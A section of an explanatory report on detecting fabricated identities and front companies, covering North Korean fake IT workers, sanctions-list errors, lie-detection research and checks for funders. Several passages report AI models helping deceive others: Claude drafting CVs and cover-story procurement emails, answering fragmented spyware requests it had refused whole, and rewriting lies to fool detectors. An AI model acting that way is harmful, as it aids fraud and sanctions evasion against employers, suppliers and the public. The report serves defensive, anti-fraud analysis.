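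These workers mostly lie about who they are and whom they serve. Many do the job they applied for, so an employer may have no false project to uncover. But employers look at much of the same evidence as investors and grant agencies, including CVs, identity documents, online profiles and video calls.

### What AI contributed to the North Korean scheme

One North Korean operation using fake IT workers reached more than 300 US companies and earned over $17 million, according to The Week's *North Korea's army of fake IT workers*. The Justice Department estimates that the whole scheme may have made hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Record. Okta, which sells identity-checking software, tracked more than 130 identities from the scheme. Only half of the targets were in the technology sector and 27% were outside the United States, according to Security Boulevard's *North Korea Remote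 Worker Scam Goes Global, Expands Target Industries* (2025).

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how some of these workers used the company's AI model, Claude, to invent careers, write CVs and cover letters, and get help during coding tests. But interview preparation made up only 10% of their activity, and most of the rest was programming. Anthropic judged about 80% of the use to be consistent with someone who already had a job. These workers seem to have used AI more to maintain a false identity than to create one. A front company also has to maintain its false identity, since investors and customers may ask it technical questions for years.

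Anthropic concluded that the workers could not write code or professional English without AI. North Korea used to train such people for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send out, and Anthropic thinks AI has removed that limit. But its data covers only people who used Claude, which would exclude a well-trained North Korean programmer who needed no help, so we can't tell from the report how many of the workers depend on AI.

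AI has also altered faces. The FBI (2025) warned in January that North Korean workers had used face-swapping technology in video interviews. According to the security company SOCRadar, Microsoft found two identities with photographs made from the same AI-enhanced image. Fortune (2025) reports that CrowdStrike, another security company, said the workers "very likely" used deepfakes to change their faces during live calls. CrowdStrike also saw workers searching for face-swapping software and paying for deepfake services, which is good evidence that they wanted to use deepfakes but not that the deepfakes worked.

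Listening carefully may not reveal that a caller's voice is fake. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which people correctly identified an AI-generated voice only about 60% of the time. About 80% of the time, they thought an AI copy and the real voice belonged to the same person. An investor who phones a referee whose voice she knows could therefore mistake an AI copy for the referee.

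Even so, North Korean workers increasingly pay other people to help them. The FBI says they hire Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings, take drug tests and give fingerprints. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports on a group that used AI in interviews and also relied on a US "laptop farm", where a helper keeps employers' laptops online so that the workers appear to be in the country. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* also describes accomplices in Japan, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

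A paid stand-in has a real face and voice, so even a perfect deepfake detector wouldn't flag them. But every helper might talk to the police. AI has made the written part of the fraud easier, but the workers still need accomplices for anything that requires someone's physical presence or an address.

### How employers found them

Two new employees at one company each submitted a Chinese identity card. The photographs of the backs showed identical damage because both had been made from the same card. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes this as one of five suspected North Korean cases that the security company Huntress handled in 2026. The two employees also had passports issued one day apart and addresses on the same street. A recruiter might have missed all of these matches without comparing the two files.

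In another case, an Australian firm became suspicious of three employees who said they were Chinese. Huntress examined six months of login records and found that fewer than half of each account's actions fell within expected working hours. Activity peaked at 9 a.m. Pyongyang time. Seoul and Tokyo share that time zone, so the peak alone proved little, but the accounts had also connected repeatedly through services that hide a user's location, and the workers' identity documents looked forged.

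One discovery came from comparing two applicants, and the other from records that the employer's systems made automatically after the hire. Neither depended on recognising AI. The FBI also advises companies to compare applicants, looking for any who share CV text or contact details. A grant agency could do this with the applications it already holds.

The FBI warns that no single sign reliably identifies these workers and that aggressive checks carry an unusually high risk of false positives. Remote-access software, for instance, is common among honest remote staff. Filtering out names linked to the scheme can also hurt the people whose identities the workers stole. The FBI therefore advises companies to combine several weak signs and review them properly before acting.

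### An AI-written civilian explanation

The North Korean workers wanted salaries, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case closer to this report's subject, in which a buyer used Claude to help disguise purchases. The user claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, and Anthropic thinks the goods were probably for Russian government and defence customers.

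For one order, the user wanted to buy German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, through a distributor in China. The user said the customer needed them for civilian biomedical work. Claude drafted requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian. The requests described the buyer as someone in foreign outreach at an unnamed research organisation, but asked for delivery to Russia.

AI made these emails fluent in three languages, but the story was still incomplete. A supplier could have asked which research organisation wanted the instruments, then called its laboratory. The German manufacturer had less chance to check, because it might have seen only an order from a Chinese distributor. The user also relied on real intermediaries. Claude helped find some of them and explain the costs of an existing import route, but the companies had to exist and agree to handle the goods.

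Anthropic could see the user's instructions, but a supplier would have seen only the finished email. AI companies are now a fourth group that may catch a cover story, alongside sellers and export officials, funders, and investors. They can still miss things. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for attack drones, but eight of them did only ordinary freelance work. A user who appeared to be developing a Chinese anti-torpedo system gave Claude a cover story too, claiming to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. AI companies also can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers.

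### What AI can make consistent

The FBI says North Korean workers create fake companies and official-looking documents to win over potential helpers. People could forge such documents cheaply before LLMs existed, so the main thing AI adds is that it can keep a large set of them consistent with one another.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dishonest applicant writes 20 documents by hand and each has a 5% chance of contradicting the others. About 64% of such files would contain at least one contradiction. If AI cut the chance to 0.5% per document, fewer than 10% would. A reviewer who relied on catching contradictions would lose most of the evidence. Honest files contain mistakes too, so neither a very tidy file nor a slightly untidy one proves whether the applicant is honest.

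| Part of the front | What AI can produce | What someone else may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Staff profiles | A career, a photograph and a CV that match | Records at the university and former employers |
| Company website | Years of news about projects and customers | The date the company was registered |
| Invoices and references | Matching amounts, dates and names | The bank's ledger and the customer's own accounts |
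| End-user statement | A plausible civilian use | Delivery records, and the building where the goods should be |
| Video call | A different face or voice | The memory of someone who has met the person |

AI cannot change the records in the last column by writing more text. If a bridge-monitoring firm's website describes work done in 2012 but the firm was registered in 2025, a reviewer can ask about the discrepancy. But outside records also have weaknesses. A front company can register honestly under its own name, and the North Korean workers rent social-media accounts with years of genuine history. The reviewer also has to reach the real record, and the GameOn director allegedly went to the bank and still did not get it.

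### Errors in an EU sanctions list

Sanctions lists are among the outside records that sellers and banks rely on most. On 12 October 2026, EU foreign ministers added about 1,600 people and organisations to the EU's list for Russia. Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026) reports that this was the largest single expansion since the full-scale war in Ukraine began, and that more than half of the new entries had ties to ballistic missile production.

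Two weeks later, *Copy-paste from Brussels* (Lyndell, Panov and colleagues, 2026), an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, described numerous errors in the list. Some words mixed Latin and Cyrillic letters. In one address, the town of Krasnoe Selo became "Krasnoe village" but the street name was left in Russian. Some companies had closed long ago. The list gave only two standard reasons for all 1,569 entries, whereas earlier lists had generally explained each one.

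The headline attributes the list to an LLM, but in the article this is only an inference. The company names are spelled much as an ordinary programming library would spell them, and either an LLM or a person might have written a script that used it. InternetUA's *З помилками і без згадки про Китай* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, also mentions an older mistake. In February 2025 the EU listed a comedian under his stage name with the wrong year of birth, and it had not corrected the entry a year and a half later. The errors are therefore better evidence of poor checking than of AI use.

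The EU's diplomatic service, which compiled the list, denies using AI. Its spokesman, Christian Wigand, told Le Monde that experts prepare every file and that each one is checked individually, including by lawyers, though staff may use various tools for formatting and sometimes for translation. His reply appears in *ЕС напортачил даже с этим* (2026), a translation of the Le Monde article by the Russian state-run site InoSMI. The denial may be accurate, because software could have introduced the odd spellings without an LLM choosing whom to sanction. But a careful individual check would probably have caught words written in two alphabets.

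The missing identifying details matter more than the spelling. According to Le Monde, the list gave no date of birth or passport number for any of its 743 people. Wigand said the law does not require a date of birth. But without one, a bank or exporter may miss a listed person or stop someone else with the same name.

Later lists had similar gaps. The Insider's *Half of the Russians in new EU sanctions package listed with incomplete* (2026) examined two lists from 16 November. One had no date of birth for 16 of its 30 people. The other had errors in the names or legal forms of only two of its 101 organisations, but it gave two of its 12 people taxpayer numbers that belonged to someone else.

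### AI tools on the reviewer's side

**Matching names.** A reviewer may know a person's name only in Latin letters while the useful records are in Russian or Chinese. Software can search for likely spellings in several alphabets, but it cannot make up for a missing date of birth. The EU spelled Elena Grigoryeva's surname "Grigoreva" on the November list. The Insider found 1,361 current and former sole traders with her name in Russia's business registry. Even if the sanctioned woman is one of them, a match on the name alone would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being right. If their dates of birth were spread evenly over 50 years, the chance that any of the others shared hers would be only about 7%.

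**Tracing ownership.** Software can follow shareholdings through several company registers faster than a person can. It usually relies on identification numbers, because many people and companies share names, but the numbers can be wrong. The November list gives the businessman Ruslan Baysarov a taxpayer number that belongs to Tatyana Kim, who founded the online marketplace Wildberries. A program matching on that number could flag Kim's companies as Baysarov's. Reviewers should be able to see which record produced each link, so that they can find such errors within minutes.

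An LLM could compare the bridge-monitoring firm's order with its declared use by looking up how many sensors a bridge normally needs, but it might invent the figure. Lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government warn that invented data can lead buyers to misjudge a company, though they give no error rates. They add that tools trained on standard contracts can miss risks in unusual ones. Such tools might therefore miss clauses that would reveal a hidden military customer. The reviewer should check the source of any figure before using it against an applicant.

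**Flagging dual-use research.** In May 2026, someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, at a military research institute. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether the work was meant for a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Software can notice a risky experiment and a military address in the same file, but it can't tell from them what the scientists intend, and an applicant with a cover story would leave out the address.

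AI may also miss a purpose that becomes clear only when several files are read together. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user who was building spying software, but was less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks. A tool that reads grant proposals one at a time could similarly find nothing wrong with a project spread across three, though Anthropic's case was not a test of grant review.

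Before relying on one of these tools, an agency should ask how many concealed projects and how many honest ones the tool was tested on. If a tool raises no false alarms on 100 honest files, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At the invented agency with 10,000 applications, it could then flag about 300 honest applicants. The test files should also resemble the agency's own, because a tool that does well on American companies may do badly on Chinese names or newly founded firms.

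### Testing reviewers on AI-made fronts

None of these cases shows whether AI-made fronts are harder to detect than human-made ones. Employers and AI companies can describe only the frauds they found, and nobody set up a comparable group of human forgers. An experiment could compare the two directly.

Researchers could ask specialists to create fictitious companies, some by hand and some with AI, using the same civilian story and the same amount of time for each. They would mix the files of these companies with those of real companies that had agreed to take part. Some of the real companies should have used AI for their websites and documents, as many honest firms do. Otherwise, reviewers could score well just by flagging anything that looked AI-written.

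Sales staff, grant officers and investors would then judge the files, first from the documents alone and again after an hour to search registers and make phone calls. The difference between the two rounds would show how much the outside checks helped. The researchers should report how many fronts each group caught, how many honest companies it accused and how long it took.

If reviewers caught 60% of human-made fronts and 50% of AI-made ones, the experiment would need nearly 400 independent judgements of each kind of front to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Cowgill and colleagues recruited enough evaluators for that, so a test of that size seems feasible.

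## Which checks still work when documents can be fabricated?

Because AI can keep a whole set of false documents consistent, reviewers need evidence that applicants do not control, such as a sensor manufacturer's own sales ledger. AI should weaken checks that use the ledger much less than checks that rely on the proposal.

### Eight checks, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks eight practices, starting with those that rely least on evidence the applicant controls. Nobody has tried all eight on the same set of cover stories, so the ranking is a judgement. The costs are rough estimates for one application.

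| Practice | Who controls the evidence | Cost | Evidence for it | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the applicant's text | The applicant | An hour or two | Tailored text predicted good work on a freelance site until LLMs spread | Anyone can now get a strong proposal in minutes |
| Calling references the applicant chose | The applicant and its contacts | An hour | Can confirm that a customer exists | GameOn allegedly paid the customer that investors could have called |
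| Live technical questioning | The applicant, with less time to prepare | Half a day of a specialist's time | Mixed laboratory results and one strong airport trial | Real experts can answer, and so can people with live AI help |
| Records held by unrelated parties | A bank, registry, supplier or university | Minutes to a few days | Suppliers' records helped to discredit Iraq's hospital story | The record may be wrong, or the applicant may intercept the request |
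| Site visits | The applicant runs the site, but the visitor can choose what to examine | A day or more, plus travel | A field experiment with factory auditors | Replicas allegedly stood in for servers during an audit |
| Reconciling quantities | Suppliers, and the physical needs of the work | A few hours | Exposed the false story about Iraq's growth media | An order no larger than the civilian project needs |
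| Staged money with continuing rights | The funder controls the money and can keep asking for new evidence | Legal drafting, then a few hours per stage | Limits losses, but untested on cover stories | An applicant with other money can walk away |
| Sharing information between funders | Several funders, each with its own file | Minutes per case once a system exists | Comparing two files exposed employees with the same forged identity card | Spreads mistakes, and misses applicants who change names |

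The checks in the last two rows rank highest because they force an applicant to keep up a false story for longer and in front of more people. They also have the least direct evidence to support them. A reviewer with only one afternoon would probably learn more by working out the quantities and calling a supplier.

### Judging people by their manner

An interviewer's impression of how someone behaves is a poor guide to whether they are lying, though interviewers often trust it. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, cite an average accuracy of 54% across 206 studies with more than 20,000 judges, compared with about 50% for guessing. People commonly expect liars to avoid eye contact or look nervous. According to *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, a review of 158 possible signs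 of lying found that nearly 75% had no connection with lying.

Laboratory studies nearly always use equal numbers of true and false statements, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. Real applicants are mostly honest. At the invented agency where 10 of 10,000 applications conceal a military purpose, an interviewer who judged both honest and dishonest applicants correctly 54% of the time would flag about 4,600 honest applicants and five dishonest ones.

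Some honest applicants would be wrongly suspected more often than others. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found a correlation of 0.59 between judging people deceptive and judging them incompetent, so an engineer who explains her own project badly may look like a fraud. Training helps a little, mostly when it covers what people say. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* pooled 30 studies and found that training made people better at recognising lies but hardly any better at recognising the truth.

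### Questions the applicant did not expect

Liars often prepare answers, so an interviewer can ask about something they probably did not prepare, such as how they planned the work. A truthful person can answer from memory. *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, a 2017 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), reported 71% accuracy for a group of techniques that includes such questions. But that figure combined people's judgements with statistical analyses of transcripts. *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* separated the two and found a much smaller benefit, with people's judgements alone right 62% of the time.

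In *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*, Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) put people's accuracy at detecting lies with this approach at 60%, or 55% after correcting for bias. Judges who knew which signs to look for were 76% accurate, compared with 52% for those who did not. However, studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and few studies have tested liars who know the technique and prepare for it.

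Unexpected questions may help someone who reads the interview transcript more than they help the interviewer. In Parkhouse and Ormerod's experiment, 60 students did a task that included collecting boxes from another university building, and 60 others pretended that they had. Ten interviewers questioned them from fixed lists. Unexpected questions did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance, but people who later read the transcripts judged the answers to unexpected questions more accurately than the answers to predictable ones. A funder could therefore record its interviews, with permission, and ask a colleague who was not in the room to read the transcript.

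*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019) came closer to testing a false project purpose. The researchers told some students to plan to install a virus on a university computer, and others to plan to install presentation software. The first group prepared a cover story about the same software. Before the students could act, a supposed IT employee stopped them and asked ten questions, half of them about how they had planned their presentation. In 77 usable interviews, the liars' answers were as detailed and plausible as the truth-tellers', even on the planning questions. Both groups had received the same information about the software. Similarly, a drone engineer working for an army may know a lot about wind turbines.

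A trial at European airports had much better results. According to Science News' *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*, researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 security agents to two weeks of training in questions that test a passenger's knowledge, while the rest kept looking for suspicious behaviour. The researchers then sent 204 mock passengers through the airports for interviews of about three minutes. *Finding a needle in a haystack*, by Ormerod and Dando, reports that agents who tested passengers' accounts caught 66% of deceptive passengers, while those who looked for suspicious behaviour caught less than 5%.

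The results may differ because Parkhouse and Ormerod's interviewers had to keep to their lists and could not pursue a weak answer, or because the mock passengers had to pretend to know things they did not. The airport result may therefore apply to a broker posing as a hydrologist, but it applies much less well to a real hydrologist with a hidden sponsor.

### Evidence the applicant has not seen

An interviewer can also hold back evidence, hear the applicant's account, and then compare the two. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pooled 52 studies with about 4,370 participants to find which kinds of inconsistency distinguish liars from truth-tellers. It measured each difference between the two groups in standard deviations (*g*).

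The last column of the table converts *g* into the percentage of cases in which a reviewer, shown one liar and one truth-teller, would correctly pick out the liar. It assumes that the reviewer always picks the less consistent of the two, and that both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| What the reviewer compares | *g* | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Different parts of one account | 0.22 | 56% |
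| Two accounts by the same person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Accounts by members of a group | 0.39, but inconclusive | 61% |
| An account and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

AI is good at making an applicant's documents agree with one another, and these results suggest that such agreement was never strong evidence of honesty. Reviewers can test honesty much better by comparing the documents with an outside record.

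The gap was largest when interviewers revealed their evidence late or gradually. *A meta‐analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about guilty suspects, but warns that results from small studies may exaggerate the effect. *Lessons From Pinocchio* makes the same criticism of research on signs of deception in general. The true gap may be well below 1.38, though it would have to be much smaller to match the others in the table.

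Interviewing two founders separately is a less reliable check. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* describes an experiment in which pairs of liars agreed with each other less than honest pairs did, but only on unexpected questions, such as where things were in a room. Judgements based on these answers were 60% to 80% accurate. The pooled result for groups is inconclusive, so reviewers should treat a disagreement between founders as a reason to ask another question.

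### Details that someone else can confirm

Truthful people tend to mention more details that an interviewer could check, such as a named witness or a card payment. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* pooled 28 results and found a gap of 0.49 standard deviations. That gap implies that a reviewer comparing a truthful person with a liar would be right about 64% of the time if they judged the one with more checkable details to be truthful. The gap was smaller when participants had an incentive to seem credible, as every applicant does.

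The verifiability approach is more accurate when interviewers tell people in advance that checkable details matter, according to *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*. Honest people can then supply more of these details, while liars who do so risk exposure. A grant agency could ask on its application form for the names of two people outside the company who have seen the prototype work.

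Many of these experiments only count details. A reviewer should also check whether a few of the details are true, because an LLM can invent any number of names and dates.

### Applicants who use AI to prepare, or during the interview

AI can make written lies harder to recognise. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) asked an AI model to rewrite 262 invented stories about personal experiences. Human and machine judges did no better than chance on stories rewritten to fool their own kind, but both still beat chance on stories rewritten to fool the other.

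*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tested software trained to spot invented stories. People and an AI model rewrote lies that the software had confidently caught. The software then accepted 52.7% of the people's rewrites and 90.6% of the AI's. The rewriters could see its verdict and try again, which an applicant usually cannot do. But even when the AI reworded each lie only once, with no instruction to deceive, the software accepted 35%.

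The software's accuracy also fell from 78% on the type of story it had learned from to between 51% and 59% on hotel reviews, opinions, future plans and courtroom statements.

People can also use AI to answer questions in live interviews. In a 2025 survey by the networking app Blind, cited by Built In, one in five US workers reported secretly using AI during job interviews. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), a paper on university exams in which an AI examiner questions students aloud, argues that a memorised answer breaks down within one or two follow-up questions. It concedes that the transcript or video alone would not reveal a fluent student repeating answers from a second AI system.

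According to the paper, a student who rehearses enough to answer any follow-up question has learned the material. That is good for a university but doesn't help a funder looking for a hidden sponsor. Meeting in person without devices would prevent most live coaching.

The finding that a person's manner is a poor guide to whether they are lying probably carries over to expert applicants, since they have more practice at presenting their work. The more encouraging results are less certain to carry over, because many of the experiments involved students telling short lies about simple tasks, with little to lose and no AI. Comparing an account with outside evidence should carry over best, because the record stays the same however well the applicant speaks. An expert may still guess which records the reviewer holds and adjust the story to fit them.

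### What makes a site visit informative

Early inspections of Al Hakam did not show that it was a weapons plant, so seeing a site is not enough. A visitor learns more by choosing when to come and what to examine. Suppose a company says it has 40 drones but has passed ten of them to someone else. If the company chooses which eight to show, it will pick drones it still has. If the visitor instead picks eight serial numbers at random and asks to see those drones within the hour, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be missing.

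The visitor also has to identify the actual goods. Serial numbers should match the manufacturer's shipping list, and the drones should switch on and fly. The visitor can then compare the site with other records. If the flight logs show surveys of a particular farm in May, the farmer should remember them.

It also matters who chooses and pays the inspector. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, for two years. Plants usually hired their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019), paid them a fixed fee from a central pool.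 These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The Gujarat reform changed both who picked the auditors and who paid them, so the result does not show which change mattered more. And the auditors were measuring pollution, not looking for a secret customer. Still, a funder that accepts an inspection report from a firm the applicant hired is relying on the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

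### Six hundred sensors for forty drones

Suppose a fictional start-up wants money to survey crops from the air. It plans to fly 40 drones with two sensors each and keep 25% extra as spares:

40 × 2 = 80 sensors in use
80 × 0.25 = 20 spares
80 + 20 = 100 sensors needed

The fund has agreed to pay the sensor supplier directly, so it sees the order, which is for 600 sensors. Of these, 500 are unexplained. With the same proportion of spares, 600 sensors would equip 240 drones.

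The reviewer asks how many sensors the company will need this season and what each will be for before she mentions the order. If the founder says 600 and describes a plan for 240 drones, his answer at least matches the order. If he says about 100, she shows him the order and asks him to explain the difference. He may have an innocent reason, and he should be able to point to someone outside the company who can support it.

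| Possible explanation | Outside record that would support it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Someone typed the wrong number | The supplier's record of a correction | Whether the company corrected the order before the reviewer asked |
| The company will expand to 240 drones | An order for 200 more airframes, and contracts that farms confirm | Whether the farms have enough land to need them |
| Sensors break often | The manufacturer's failure rates and warranty returns | Each of the 80 sensors in use would have to be replaced 6.5 times to use up the order |
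| The supplier offered a bulk discount | The supplier's price list | 600 cost less than 100 only if the unit price falls by more than five-sixths |
| The manufacturer will stop making the sensor | A dated notice to customers | Whether the notice came before the order |
| The company is buying for other firms too | Those firms' own orders | What each of those firms will use the sensors for |

Like the missing growth media in Iraq, the surplus shows only that the stated activity does not account for everything bought. It does not show that the start-up works for an army. The founder could be planning to resell the sensors to other farmers at a profit and have kept quiet for fear the fund would object.

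The fund can go ahead with part of the project while it waits for an answer. It pays for the 40 drones and 100 sensors, and asks the supplier not to ship the other 500. It releases the next payment when the company delivers maps of agreed fields and the farmers confirm that the drones flew there. Under the contract, the fund can also count the equipment at two days' notice, and the company needs the fund's consent before selling or lending any of it.

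If the farms confirm the expansion, the fund releases the other 500 sensors. An honest start-up may lose a few weeks and perhaps the discount. If no explanation holds up, the fund can cancel the rest of the order and consider telling the export authorities. A start-up with a wealthy hidden sponsor could still buy the sensors with other money, so staged funding protects the fund better than it protects the public.

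### When each funder sees only part of the project

The calculation in the drone example works only if the reviewer sees the whole purchase. If six funders each paid for 100 sensors for the same 40 drones, every file would balance, and the problem would appear only when someone compared the files.

Funders can find this out without exchanging whole proposals. They could ask applicants for permission to share a short record containing the company's name and registration number, the equipment each funder paid for, and any concern that a reviewer raised or resolved. A funder would then ask the others whether they had paid for sensors for this company. Asking permission protects honest applicants' ideas, and a refusal would be worth asking about.

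Each shared record needs a date, a source and any later corrections. Funders who share records will still miss a company that applies under several names unless they also compare bank details, addresses or equipment serial numbers.

### What small funders can afford

A small charity cannot send an engineer to every applicant, but it can spend about three hours checking each application for equipment. In that time, a programme officer can look up the company's registration date and owners, work out how much equipment the project needs, and call one supplier and one customer using phone numbers found outside the application. For 30 grants a year, this takes about 90 hours.

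Paying suppliers directly costs almost nothing and shows the charity what the applicant ordered. Splitting each grant into two payments is also cheap. The charity might also visit three randomly chosen grantees each year. If it makes 30 grants of $50,000 a year and each visit costs $2,000, the visits cost 0.4% of the money it gives away. Several charities could share an inspector and pay the fee from a common pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, so that no grantee chooses or pays its own inspector.

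### Projects with nothing to count

Many of these checks are of little use for pure research. A mathematician who studies how to coordinate large groups of drones may need only a salary and a laptop, so a funder would learn nothing from her purchases or from visiting her office. She can answer any technical question whether her sponsor is a farming cooperative or an army. Withholding the next payment limits what the funder spends, but it cannot recover results she has already shared.

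The funder can still compare a scientist's declared affiliations with her publications, and ask who else pays for the work and who sees the results before publication. UT Ventures suggests using server logs to test a company's claims about automation. If the research uses a lot of computing, a funder may be able to check that use against the research plan in the same way. For example, if a crop model should need 2,000 hours of computing and the bill shows 30,000, the funder can ask the scientist what the rest was for. A bill from an outside provider is better evidence than a log she keeps herself.

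### When the purpose changes after funding

Checks made before an award cannot detect a military purpose that arises later. Iraq's Al Dawrah plant was built to make livestock vaccine, and the weapons programme took it over later. A start-up may truthfully say in its application that it plans to serve farmers, then accept a military customer when money runs short.

UT Ventures advises investors to ask whether a product's intended use has changed significantly since the last funding round, and why. A funder can also require the company to report any new owner, major customer or transfer of equipment within 30 days. Companies have the most reason to comply while the funder still owes them money. After the last payment, a small charity may have a contractual right to inspect the drones but no practical way to enforce it in another country.
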